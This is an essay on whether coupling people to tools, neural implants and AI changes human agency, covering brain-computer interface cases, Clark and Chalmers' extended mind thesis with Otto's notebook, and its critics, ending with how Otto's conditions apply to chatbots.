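# Tools, Implants and AI: Does Coupling People to Computers Change Human Agency?

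## Agency, tools and implants: the basic ideas

People have used stone tools for around three million years, worn artificial body parts for about three thousand years and carried electronic implants since the 1950s. A more recent device is the brain-computer interface (BCI), which records brain activity and turns it into commands or text. This is an example of coupling, a two-way connection in which person and device continuously affect each other. Philosophers, engineers and ethicists disagree about what coupling does to people, and advanced AI has intensified the disagreement. Some hold that humans were always part machine, so AI only continues that history, while others hold that AI is a new kind of thing. Some people want to merge with AI. Others think that close coupling weakens human agency, which is the capacity to set aims, act on them, and control and answer for what one does.

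One case shows why the question is hard. In the summer of 2023, surgeons placed four small grids of electrodes in the brain of a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that had paralysed him and badly slurred his speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He used it to speak and to move the pointer on his own computer, and he kept a full-time job. To move the pointer, he imagines moving his right hand. A program infers the direction he intends from the electrical activity in his brain and moves the pointer that way.

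If the program only translates the man's brain signals into pointer movements, it seems right to say that he moved the pointer. But software can do more than translate. When he steers with his eyes instead of the implant, the system pulls the pointer towards the centre of nearby buttons, which makes them easier to hit. Suppose an engineer added the same pull to the pointer he controls with the implant, then made it stronger. A weak pull would only smooth his path, but a strong enough one would bring the pointer to the button whatever he imagined, and the two cases might look much alike to him.

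An experiment without implants puts the problem into one line of arithmetic. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a person and a program share a pointer whose position is the average of their two positions:

pointer = (person + program) / 2

The formula gives the participant and the program equal weight, but the program alone determines where the movement ends. It picks a target at random and, at every time step, calculates the position that will keep the average on a direct course to that target. If the participant strays to the left, the program compensates on the right. The participant has only a little influence over the exact path.

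### Agency, sense of agency and autonomy

The question "who moved it?" is difficult partly because it combines several questions. Agency is a capacity, and sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who controls an action. Autonomy concerns the source of the action: a person acts autonomously when she acts on wishes and reasons that she would, on reflection, accept as her own. People do not keep these concepts separate in everyday speech or in interviews with patients. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* warns that a patient may take "autonomy" to mean independence while the investigator means self-determination.

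Imagine a paralysed woman with a robotic arm on her wheelchair, who wants a drink.

Suppose the arm pours whenever its camera detects an empty glass, and she happens to be trying to pour at that moment. She has a sense of agency, because she feels that she poured, but she did not control the arm. If the arm instead follows her brain signals exactly but feels like a stranger's, she has control without the sense of agency. In a third case, she steers the arm and feels that she is steering it, but she pours a whisky because a new setting on a brain stimulator has given her a craving that she would disown if she thought about it. She then has both agency and the sense of agency, but lacks autonomy.

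The remaining combination, autonomy without agency, is less clear-cut. Suppose the woman's arm has a flat battery, so she asks a carer to pour her drink, for reasons entirely her own. She is self-determined but moves nothing. *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* (Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021), a study of people who live with neural devices, treats agency as a precondition of autonomy, which rules this combination out. It defines agency as the capacity to enact one's intention on the world, and by that measure the woman still has some, since she gets her drink by giving an instruction. A person can therefore remain autonomous after losing control over a movement, but not after losing every means of acting.

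The gap between feeling and fact also appears outside thought experiments. One BCI user, quoted in *Consent in flux* from an interview study, said, "When there was a wrong command, I got cross with myself". The user took the blame, but the remark leaves open whether the user's concentration had lapsed or the program had misread a good signal. Schönau and colleagues point to errors in the other direction. A person may become more impulsive after an operation to implant a brain stimulator and never notice, while the family is baffled. The philosopher Adina Roskies, replying to them in *Dimensions of Agency* (2021), singled out this gap between perception and outside measures as important. It matters for what follows because much of the evidence on neural devices consists of users' accounts of how it feels.

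### Four questions to put to any device

It helps, then, to replace "who moved it?" with narrower questions:

1. Who set the aim?
2. Who controlled how it was done?
3. Would the person, on reflection, own the result?
4. Could she stop, or do without the device?

This is a working list, not one drawn from a single theory. The first two questions come from the philosophy of action, which explains what people do by their intentions. Elisabeth Pacherie, a philosopher whom Schönau and colleagues cite, distinguishes three levels of intention: a plan for the future, a decision to act now, and the motor intention that guides the limb. The distinction is useful because devices can work at different levels. The ALS patient moves his pointer by imagining hand movements, so the device works near the motor level and he still makes the plan. Software that chose which web page he should open would work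 near the planning level.

The other two questions come mainly from neuroethics, the ethics of interventions in the brain, and from the design of assistive systems. In *Self++*, a proposal for AI assistants in virtual and augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) asks that users keep the right to "endorse, contest, and override" what a system does. Endorsing here means owning the result, and overriding means being able to stop it.

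The list gives mixed answers for the man with ALS. He set the aims, but he and the program shared control of the execution. His speech provides better evidence about ownership than his pointer does, because Card and colleagues asked him to rate each sentence the program decoded. He marked 53.3% of the 183,060 sentences as right at once, corrected another 12.9%, and marked 26.1% as mostly right. The mostly right sentences are the interesting ones because each contains something he did not try to say.

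The fourth question has two parts, because a person can be free to switch a device off at any moment and still have very poor alternatives to it. The implant user could start and stop pointer control by glancing at an on-screen button. But his other ways of communicating were much slower. Before the implant, he communicated through expert interpreters at 6.8 words a minute or typed with a head-operated mouse at 6.3. With the implant, he averaged 56. He also needed his carers for about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment.

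The list deliberately leaves out the sense of agency. How an action feels is evidence, sometimes good evidence, of whether the person would own it, but the woman with the automatic arm shows that the feeling alone is not enough to determine this.

### The map by Schönau and colleagues

Schönau and colleagues divide the field differently, and their scheme covers some issues that the four questions don't. They place the user at the centre of a map with four dimensions, each tied to an ability the user needs. Responsibility depends on exercising control over an action. Privacy depends on negotiating who gets access to one's information, decisions and body. Authenticity depends on keeping some continuity between one's past, present and future self. Trust, by which they mostly mean self-trust, depends on being able to rely on one's own senses when some of what one feels comes from a machine.

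They criticize earlier ethicists for taking these issues one at a time. Using invented cases, they argue that trouble in one dimension spreads to the others. In one case, Rachel, who has a spinal cord injury, shakes a visitor's hand with a robotic arm that sends sensations back to her brain. The visitor cries out as if crushed, but Rachel's feedback registers a gentle grasp. She must either trust the feedback and risk hurting someone again, or trust the cry and stop believing what she feels. This could easily lead her to doubt whether she was responsible, and then to an inspection of the arm's records, which raises privacy concerns.

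Armando, who has ALS, communicates through an implant that picks out concepts. A friend visits when Armando doesn't want company. He thinks of telling the friend to leave, but decides to offer an invitation to watch television instead. The device outputs "leave" anyway. This is a failure of control, which the four questions cover, but they don't separately cover what most people would find worst, that others have learned a thought he had decided to keep to himself.

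Schönau and colleagues report a dispute over who is responsible when a BCI causes harm, such as a crushed hand or hurt feelings. Some writers speak of a "responsibility gap", because the close link between user and machine can hide which of them caused the action. Others tie responsibility to the user's place in the control loop, so that it decreases as a malfunction pushes her out of the loop. Against both, Jens Clausen has argued that BCIs raise no ethical problems beyond those of conventional therapy, and Gerd Grübler that users are ultimately responsible for unintended results because they deliberately took on the risk. Grübler's argument is weakest for the users who most need a BCI. Someone who could otherwise communicate at only six words a minute has accepted the risk, but it is a stretch to say that this makes him responsible for every misreading by the program.

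Another view is that person and machine share agency. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* compares neural devices to the help that caregivers and family provide, and concludes that user and device take part in "a kind of co-agency". The comparison has some merit, since people with disabilities often act through others and are still the ones acting. But a carer can understand an instruction, object to it and later explain what she did. Schönau and colleagues hold that assistive devices are not agents, at least on the face of it, and cannot act out of good will. Co-agency may therefore describe how the help works without settling who should be held responsible when it goes wrong.

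The map's makers acknowledge that it is limited because it concentrates on the user's own experience. The four questions focus more on what an observer could check.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Whether a device has taken over the "how" of an action depends on what happens between the brain and the screen. The ALS patient's system has the usual parts.

Four grids of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, sit in the part of his motor cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Imagined hand movements could also be decoded from signals there. Wires run from the grids to connectors fixed to his skull. Each electrode picks up the voltage around nearby nerve cells, and the system samples it 30,000 times a second. Software then reduces the recording to two measures per electrode. One is how often the voltage crosses a threshold, a sign that a nearby cell has fired. The other is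 the power of the signal in the frequency band where such firing shows up.

Next comes the decoder, the program that infers what the user intends from these numbers. The simplest kind for a pointer is linear:

v = Wx + b

Here x is the list of measurements at one moment, v is the pointer's velocity, with a horizontal and a vertical part, W is a table of weights and b is a constant offset. Each weight sets how strongly activity at one electrode pushes the pointer in one direction. The user tries to reach a series of targets on the screen, and the program uses the known target positions to fit the weights that best turn the recorded activity into movement towards them. Brain signals drift, so he repeats this calibration every day. Card and colleagues began with a linear decoder and later replaced it with a recurrent neural network, a learned program that carries information forward from one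 moment to the next. The average time he needed to gain control of the pointer fell from 2 minutes to 0.8 minutes.

The output can be a pointer or, in other systems, a robotic arm. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a man in California, paralysed in all four limbs, who drove a real car in Michigan by moving a cursor to control its speed and steering.

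Users see where the pointer went and adjust. Much of their control depends on this feedback, because the first inference is often rough. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), researchers tracked activity in the motor cortex of two paralysed men as they made short and long pointer movements. During longer movements, new input appeared to reach the motor cortex while the pointer was already moving. If the brain had fully specified each movement in advance, the activity should have developed from its starting state without such input. The study has only two participants, and it leaves open whether the input comes from watching the pointer or from somewhere else. Still, the result is consistent with users steering throughout the movement, not just giving an order at the start. Software that straightens the pointer's path takes over some of that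 steering.

A recording implant of this kind carries information out of the brain, while a stimulating implant delivers current to the brain or nerves. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve to produce hearing, and deep brain stimulation delivers pulses through electrodes far below the brain's surface, for example to reduce tremor. Some systems both record and stimulate. *New Tech Offers Glimpse Into Future of BCIs* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2025) describes a person who controls a robotic arm with his brain and, through stimulation, feels touch on the robot's hand as if it were his own. Closed-loop devices measure brain activity and adjust their own stimulation without waiting for a request. Whether an implant records or stimulates matters to the four questions because stimulation can change what the user wants. When a recording implant misfires, the user still wants the same thing and can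 see that she did not get it.

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word comes next. The ALS patient's speech system uses such models to turn probable speech sounds into probable sentences. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little instruction along the way.

### From stone tools to implants

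Set out by date, the devices bunch up at the recent end. Several of the early dates will move if archaeologists find something older.

| Date | Earliest known example or first case |
|---|---|
| About 3.3 million years ago | Stone tools at Lomekwi in Kenya; some archaeologists doubt the find and start the record at about 2.6 million years |
| About 3300 BCE | Writing, in Mesopotamia |
| About 950–700 BCE | An artificial big toe of wood and leather from Egypt, among the oldest known working prostheses |
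| 1957 | In Paris, André Djourno and Charles Eyriès stimulate a deaf patient's auditory nerve with an implanted electrode, the forerunner of the cochlear implant |
| 1958 | In Stockholm, Åke Senning implants the first pacemaker, which Rune Elmqvist had built |
| 1987 | In Grenoble, Alim-Louis Benabid and colleagues begin modern deep brain stimulation, for tremor |
| Late 1990s | In Atlanta, a paralysed patient of Philip Kennedy moves a cursor through an electrode in his brain |
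| 2004 | The first participant in the BrainGate trials receives an implant |

The date of the first stone tool is weak evidence of when people came to depend on tools. In SAPIENS's podcast *In Search of the First Cyborg* (2024), the archaeologist Jonathan Page treats toolmaking methods as recipes and compares their length with that of chimpanzees' methods. In his data, the recipes are short for much of the archaeological record, but human ancestors relied on complex ones by about 800,000 years ago.

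Pacemakers, cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation are established treatments, but implanted BCIs remain rare. The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* cites a 2024 review that found 67 volunteers in 21 research groups from 1998 to the end of 2023. In *Brain-computer interface trials are taking off* (2026), Mariska Vansteensel, a BCI researcher in Utrecht, gave a newer estimate of "around 150 people". *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), from the Chinese trade site 科技区角, reported about 120 people in China alone in November 2026, counting those who still had a device and had carried it for more than a month. The last two figures may overlap and rest on different ways of counting, so they can't simply be added together. The same Chinese report describes what it calls the first invasive BCI to win approval for sale, in March 2026. The system reads brain signals and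 drives an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal cord injuries to grasp. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it.

In the United States the implants are still experimental. Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, has more than 30 participants and permission from the Food and Drug Administration to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission is not approval of the device. Most evidence about life with a BCI therefore comes from a few hundred people at most, nearly all of them with severe paralysis.

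The vocabulary of merging people with machines is much older than these devices. Two terms date from 1960, and they describe different ambitions. One is "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined in a paper on space travel. According to SAPIENS, they proposed altering humans to cope with space instead of altering space to suit humans. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* (Prahl and Li, 2025) quotes the original definition of a cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". This means that the added parts would help keep the body's internal state steady without the person having to think about them. A pacemaker comes close to meeting this definition.

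J. C. R. Licklider, an American computer scientist, wanted computers to help people think. He predicted a "man-computer symbiosis" with "very close coupling between the human and the electronic members of the partnership", in which each would supply what the other lacked. Clynes and Kline wanted machinery that would work without the person noticing and leave them free for other things, whereas Licklider wanted a machine that would take part in the work the person was attending to. With a machine like that, it is much less obvious who sets the aim.

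## The view that humans have always been part machine

Licklider placed his symbiosis in the future, but the philosopher Andy Clark thinks people entered one long ago. When he wrote *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), he had no implants and didn't wear glasses, yet he described himself as "slowly becoming more and more a Cyborg" and told his readers that they were too. He meant that people already think with speech, paper and software as well as with nerve cells. If he is right, someone who receives an implant or starts working with an AI system is adding another part of a kind that humans have always had.

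The view combines two claims. The first, the extended mind thesis, is that things outside the body can literally be parts of a person's mind. The second is that brains are built to take in outside resources. These claims need different evidence, and someone can accept that brains rely heavily on tools while denying that any tool is part of a mind.

### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and his fellow philosopher David Chalmers gave the thesis its classic defence in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They start with the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall from the top of the screen and the player must fit them into the gaps below. To find out whether a shape will fit, a player can turn it in her imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio worked out that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about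 300 on the screen, including about 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button before they know where the shape should go, because seeing it turned helps them decide. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier. Pouring cement into a hole in a dam, by contrast, is a pragmatic action, because people do it to fill the hole.

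Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the game does. Most people would probably say that the implant's work is part of her thinking. But the implant performs the same computation as the button, so treating the two differently needs a justification. The implant's location inside her head justifies the difference only if the mind ends at the skull, which is the assumption in dispute.

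Their general rule has become known as the parity principle. It holds that if some part of the world does a job that everyone would readily call part of a cognitive process if it went on inside the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process for as long as it does the job. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark adds a Martian born with fast-rotation equipment in its head. He thinks nobody would hesitate to call the Martian's rotations mental, and that it would be odd not to call the human player's rotations mental only because she got her equipment from a shop.

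Under the principle, people should judge a process as they would if they didn't know where it took place. This doesn't imply that a button works like a brain. The principle is only as strong as that judgement, so a reader who has doubts about the implant will have no reason to accept the button.

Clark and Chalmers also consider how tight the connection must be. They point out that removing a coupled device lowers a person's performance, as removing a piece of her brain would. That test alone is too permissive, since a power cut also lowers a Tetris player's performance. They partly accept the idea that a mind consists of what a person can bring to any task, wherever she is, and conclude from it that the coupling must be reliable. A calculator that an engineer always carries would meet this requirement, unlike a borrowed one.

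### Otto's notebook

The Tetris example concerns a process that lasts less than a second. The case of Otto extends the argument to what people believe, want and remember even when they are not thinking about it, which makes up much of what they call their minds.

Clark and Chalmers compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as a stored memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, identical from the skin inwards,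 who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He believes that the museum is on 51st Street and walks there, so the two men's beliefs differ only because their notebooks do.

Critics usually respond that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and asks why nobody describes Inga that way. One could say that she believed only that her memory held the address, and then consulted her memory. That sounds absurd because she uses her memory without thinking about it. Clark supposes that Otto uses his notebook the same way.

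Other differences between Otto and Inga are smaller than they look. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep either. Someone could steal the notebook, but someone could also impair Inga's memory by getting her drunk. Otto does have to use his eyes to look something up, and Inga doesn't. Clark and Chalmers reply that this difference matters only if one has already decided that the notebook is outside Otto's mind.

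They do not want to say that people believe everything they could look up, so they list the features that make Otto's case a good one:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

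Clark and Chalmers call the fourth condition arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without endorsing them. Clark leaves it off his later list. Under that shorter list, the Tetris implant counts as part of a person's mind, but a book on a shelf at home does not. Other people usually don't meet the conditions, but occasionally they can. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper story about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied at tournaments on his wife, Nell, who rarely forgot them.

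The trust condition is open to doubt. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes "Dotto", a normal man who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always correct. Dotto fails the condition, but it would be strange to conclude that his memory for names lies outside his mind. If a memory in the head can be part of the mind without being trusted, parity gives no obvious reason to require trust for something outside the head.

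### Brains that count on outside help

Otto is unusual. Clark's wider claim is that everyone resembles him to some degree, and that human intelligence depends on it.

Clark starts from the theory that brains work by completing patterns. A few bars bring back a whole song, and a glimpse of a tail brings a rat to mind. Such a brain is good at recognizing faces and catching things but poor at long chains of logical steps ("Good at Frisbee, Bad at Logic", as Clark puts it). Yet people plan holidays and run economies. Clark argues that they manage this by using outside props to break a hard problem into pieces that a pattern-completing brain can handle. To multiply 667 by 999 on paper, a person multiplies 9 by 7, which she knows by heart, writes down the result, multiplies 9 by 6, and so on, so she never has to hold the whole problem in her head.

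Writing works in a similar way. An author reads old notes, writes a reaction in the margin and rereads it. She moves a paragraph, and the new order gives her another idea. Clark thinks an author who credits the finished article to her brain alone is partly mistaken, because the argument took shape through the interaction between her brain and the page.

On this view, speech, counting, written text, numerals, printing and digital media are a series of what Clark calls "mindware upgrades", each of which changed how people could think as well as how much they could store. Clark and Chalmers compare language to the water around a fish. A fish swims efficiently partly because it uses swirls in the water, including some it makes with its own tail. Similarly, people put words into the world, and those words then drive their next thoughts.

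Clark suggests that humans do this so much more than other animals because they have a long childhood and a brain that stays unusually open to change. He draws on Steve Quartz and Terry Sejnowski, who hold that experience leads the growing brain to build new circuits as well as adjust old ones. A child who grows up among books would then develop a brain partly fitted to books. Clark offers this as one possible explanation and says that the question is largely unresolved. His caution is warranted, because although people clearly learn to rely on writing, this doesn't show that evolution prepared them to rely on later technologies.

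### Rakes, rods and artificial hands

Experiments can test whether a brain includes a tool in its representation of the body. In the best-known one, reported in 1996, Atsushi Iriki and colleagues trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded single nerve cells in the parietal cortex, a region that combines touch and vision. Some cells responded both to touch on the monkey's hand and to the sight of objects near it. After the monkey had used the rake, the area in which visible objects triggered these cells extended along the tool. Merely holding the rake did not have this effect.

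One interpretation is that the monkey's brain had come to represent the rake as part of the arm. Other researchers have proposed that attention could explain the result. A monkey using the rake attends to its tip, where the food is, and this shift of attention might change how the cells respond without changing the brain's map of the body.

In 2018 Luke Miller and colleagues showed that volunteers holding a wooden rod could tell, without looking, where along its length something had struck it. The rod vibrates in a pattern that depends on where it is hit, and the hand detects that pattern. Later brain recordings suggested that the brain locates a touch on the rod using some of the same processing it uses for a touch on the arm. This is good evidence that people can sense through an object, but it doesn't show that they experience the rod as a limb or that the brain classes it as one.

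The neuroscientist Tamar Makin has found evidence against absorption even in prostheses, which ought to be the best case for it because people wear them for years in place of a missing hand. In a study published in 2020, she and Roni Maimon-Mor scanned prosthesis users while they looked at pictures of hands, tools and artificial limbs, and examined a visual area that responds differently to hands and to tools. If users' brains treated a prosthesis as a hand, pictures of it should produce activity like that for hands. Instead, the users' responses to different kinds of prosthesis resembled each other and were distinct from their responses to both hands and tools. This grouping was stronger in those who used their prosthesis more in daily life. Pictures of users' own prostheses also produced less hand-like activity than pictures of similar-looking prostheses did in people with no limb loss.

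These brains had clearly adapted to the prosthesis, but as an artificial limb. This counts against the popular idea that a brain will absorb a device as a body part with enough practice. However, the scans measured how the brain sees a prosthesis, and its control of one might look different.

None of this refutes Clark and Chalmers. Their argument depends on what the notebook's entries do, so Otto's brain doesn't need to represent the notebook as part of Otto. For the same reason, the rake isn't proof of the extended mind. If Iriki's group did find that the brain's map of the body stretches, that finding concerns reaching and touching, and doesn't show where beliefs are.

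### What the view can reassure people about

People often use the idea that humans have always been part machine to reassure others about coupling people to computers. They may be making any of three separate claims, which are that coupling is nothing new, that it does not threaten the self, and that people will adapt.

The arguments best support the claim about novelty. If an author's exchange with her page counts as coupling, people have lived with coupling for as long as they have written, and perhaps for as long as they have talked. But that claim supports less than it seems to. Clark himself expected a change once tools "start dovetailing back", meaning that they would continually tailor themselves to their users. Otto's notebook doesn't do this. Whether we can infer much about AI from a long history with passive tools is a separate question, and the case against that inference rests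 on differences like this one.

The extended mind thesis removes the worry that relying on a device makes a person less herself, but it makes the question of who can change the device more serious. If Otto's notebook is part of him, someone who secretly changes 53rd Street to 51st in it has altered one of his beliefs without touching him. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. An ordinary tool can break or mislead its owner, but if a device is part of someone's mind, whoever controls the device has some control over that mind, and for a commercial device this may be a company.

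Brain plasticity, the rod experiments and even Makin's scans all suggest that people adapt. They show that brains change with use, but not that the change is for the better. A person can adapt to a support that harms her.

### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have been the most persistent critics of the extended mind. Their main objection is that Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer that an object is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. The heart and kidneys constantly affect each other, and a kidney can't filter blood unless the heart keeps it flowing, but the heart itself does no filtering. In the same way, they argue, a notebook may be indispensable to Otto's thinking even though all the thinking goes on in Otto.

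Adams and Aizawa need to say what a real part of a mind has that a notebook lacks, or they are relying on intuition alone. Clark discusses two proposals from their 2001 paper, the first of which is about meaning. They hold that marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas brain states have their meaning without any convention. Clark doubts that this contrast is clear, but he argues that it wouldn't help them even if it were. Someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles is using a conventional symbol, and she is certainly thinking. He also imagines Martians whose memories store images of printed words, which they later "read" internally. Nobody would say that these Martians have no memory. Adams and Aizawa concede that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve meaning that doesn't depend on convention, and Clark thinks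 this concession defeats their proposal.

Their other proposal concerns science. They suspect that a science covering both brains and objects such as notebooks, photo albums and tattoos would find no interesting laws, because human memory follows regular patterns that these objects don't share. For example, people tend to recall the first and last items of a list best, and remember more when they can group items into chunks. Clark answers that reflection alone can't settle this. He also suspects that the processes inside the head differ from one another as much as they differ from a notebook. In his view, they are united by their role in guiding reasoning and behaviour, which the notebook's entries also have.

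This also gives Clark a reply to the charge that he confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. He agrees that a notebook can't think on its own, but points out that a single neuron can't either. Each counts as part of a mind because of what it does within a larger system. The reply does show that an object needn't think to be part of something that does. But the heart and the kidney also belong to a larger system, and which connected things are parts of a mind still depends on how closely their roles must resemble those of the mind's usual parts. Clark and Chalmers favour a coarse standard, by which people must typically trust the information and let it guide their choices in roughly the usual ways. Clark admits that he doesn't see how to argue further with anyone whose intuitions differ.

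Keith Butler, another philosopher, raised an objection that bears more directly on agency. He argued that Otto's brain has the final say about what Otto does, however much the notebook helps, and that the real mind is where that control lies. Clark applies the same test inside the head, asking whether the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes if only they had the final say. Inga's stored memory of the address doesn't decide anything either, yet everyone counts it as hers. Clark's reply seems right about minds, but Butler still has a point about agency, because control may well be concentrated in one place even if the mind is not. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a similar view from Clark in 2008, when he called cognition "organism centered even when it is not organism bound" and the brain "currently the most active element". The word "currently" allows for the possibility of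 a device that is more active than its user.

### The robot that carries Otto's beliefs

Brie Gertler's criticism is more unusual, because she accepts most of the argument. In *The Narrow Mind* she lays it out in steps. The records in the notebook play the same role as the standing beliefs in Otto's brain, which are the beliefs he holds while not thinking about them. Standing beliefs are mental states, and anything that plays the same role as a mental state is itself a mental state. The records are therefore mental states, and Otto's mind includes a notebook. She thinks the reasoning is valid but the conclusion is unacceptable, so she must reject one of the premises.

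In her main case, something other than Otto's body acts on his stored beliefs. Otto programs a robot with the information from his notebook so that it can accompany him to the museum and remind him where he is going. By the reasoning above, the robot contains some of Otto's beliefs. If these beliefs cause the robot to move, are its movements things that Otto does?

If standing beliefs can produce behaviour directly, it is hard to see why the robot's behaviour would not count as Otto's action. A rule that Otto's behaviour must involve his body fits badly with the claim that nothing about skin and skull is special, and it is difficult to word the rule so that it excludes the robot but includes an artificial arm. The rule would also let in movements that do not seem to be actions. In Gertler's example, the robot acts on information Otto gave it long ago and hits him on the knee so that his leg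 shoots out. This would count as Otto's action because his body moved and his own recorded beliefs and desires caused the movement, yet it is a very clear case of something that merely happens to a person.

The defender can instead say that standing beliefs affect behaviour only through occurrent ones, those in a person's thoughts at the moment. Gertler thinks this is true, and that it undermines the case for counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind. Otto walks to 53rd Street because he has read the entry and now thinks the museum is there. If he had misread it as "51st", he would have gone to 51st Street. As long as his present thoughts stay the same, changing the notebook makes no difference to what he does.

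In one of her two further cases, Elsa once let a demon take charge of her beliefs, wrongly thinking it virtuous, and it now puts thoughts into her head as it likes. The demon is always present, its beliefs arrive without effort, she can't help endorsing them and she consented in advance. It therefore appears to meet all the conditions set in Otto's case and to qualify as part of her mind, although it looks like a clear example of an outside force. In the other, Otto shares one notebook with his twin Ingo, and each trusts the other's entries as he does his own. The brothers would then literally share particular beliefs, and Otto would have no special access to his own mind that Ingo lacked.

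Gertler's solution is to reject the step that almost nobody questions, that standing beliefs are mental states in the full sense. In her view, only what is now passing through a person's mind is strictly part of it, so the notebook is outside Otto's mind and most of the contents of Inga's memory are outside hers. Gertler kept this conclusion in the published version, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), and presented it as the true lesson of the Otto story.

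Clark and Chalmers had anticipated this restriction of the mind to conscious processing and rejected it because it reduces the self to a bundle of passing states and threatens its continuity. Gertler replies that a person's passing thoughts could owe their unity to a lasting organism that is not, strictly speaking, part of her mind. In the same way, cars from one factory form a unified group because of their shared origin, though the factory is not a car. Her view still has a serious drawback, since it implies that a person in dreamless sleep has, strictly speaking, nothing in her mind. Clark later called the restriction consistent but, to his taste, unattractive.

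One can also answer the robot case while conceding less. Clark says that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind only alongside everything else he does with information. That is missing when the robot swings at the knee, because Otto isn't weighing the stored belief against what he now wants and has no chance to change his mind. A defender of Clark's view can therefore say that the robot holds a copy of Otto's beliefs but that its movements aren't his. The defender must then admit that storing a person's beliefs in a device doesn't guarantee that the device acts for her. The case is less far-fetched than it looks, since a stimulator that acts on settings its user approved years ago raises the same doubt about whose action follows.

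### Does the cyborg story help anyone choose?

Michael Sacasas, who writes about technology and ethics, complains in *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, a post on his blog The Frailest Thing, that someone could accept the extended mind thesis and still not know whether to buy a particular device. He is criticizing Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel, who had argued that humans and technology were never separate and that critics should therefore try to democratize technology rather than humanize it. Sacasas grants their premise for the sake of argument and asks, "How does this help me think about any given technology?"

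Sacasas examines Tarnoff and Weigel's evidence, which includes research suggesting that the human hand evolved to handle stone tools. The research is less definite than they imply, and it concerns changes over many thousands of years, so it doesn't answer someone who complains that a new product is dehumanizing. Tarnoff and Weigel also concede that not every technology is good for people. Sacasas replies that anyone who says this must have some idea of what is good for people, and the claim that humans have always been cyborgs doesn't provide one. Worse, he thinks, the claim discourages criticism, because a person with a vague reservation hears that she was always a cyborg and concludes that she has no right to her reservation.

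A reply on the religion site Patheos defends the story as a source of wisdom about how people and technology developed together, which might help people choose what comes next. But the reply agrees that the story is limited on its own and can be abused, and it gives no example of a choice the story would settle.

Clark has a test for whether something is part of a mind, which Otto's notebook passes and a library book fails. But the test doesn't separate good devices from bad ones, since a notebook full of errors would pass if Otto trusted it. In an interview published by Dropbox, the file-storage company, Clark said that he was keen to understand what makes a technology enhance a mind or fail to. After more than thirty years of work, he found the principles "remarkably elusive", which puts him not far from Sacasas on this point.

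Clark made a more practical suggestion in an exchange with the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny pointed out that notebooks and maps lie in a shared space, where other people may tamper with them or plant false information, whereas signals inside the body come from parts that evolved to cooperate. People therefore need defences against what they read that they don't need against what they remember. Clark accepts much of this and proposes that the more a person lowers her defences against a source, the more it functions as part of her. If Otto noticed that someone was altering his notebook and started to double-check it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. This criterion still doesn't show which sources a person should lower her defences against, but it does identify the protection she gives up when she lets a device become part of her.

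### Otto's conditions applied to a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in conversation, now usually using a language model. Clark and Chalmers wrote long before chatbots were in everyday use, and thought the Internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go much further in *AI as Part of Self*, proposing to treat AI as a working component of individual cognition.

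Constant access is the easiest condition to meet, at least for some people. A phone is with its owner about as often as the notebook is with Otto, and an occasional lost connection matters no more than Otto being without his notebook in the shower. But the condition also requires that the user rarely act without consulting the program when it is relevant. Someone who asks it about most things, from recipes to quarrels, might qualify, but someone who uses it once a week for help with a spreadsheet does not. It doesn't matter whether the user could have managed alone. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) imagine an Inga who knows the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway, and they see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's.

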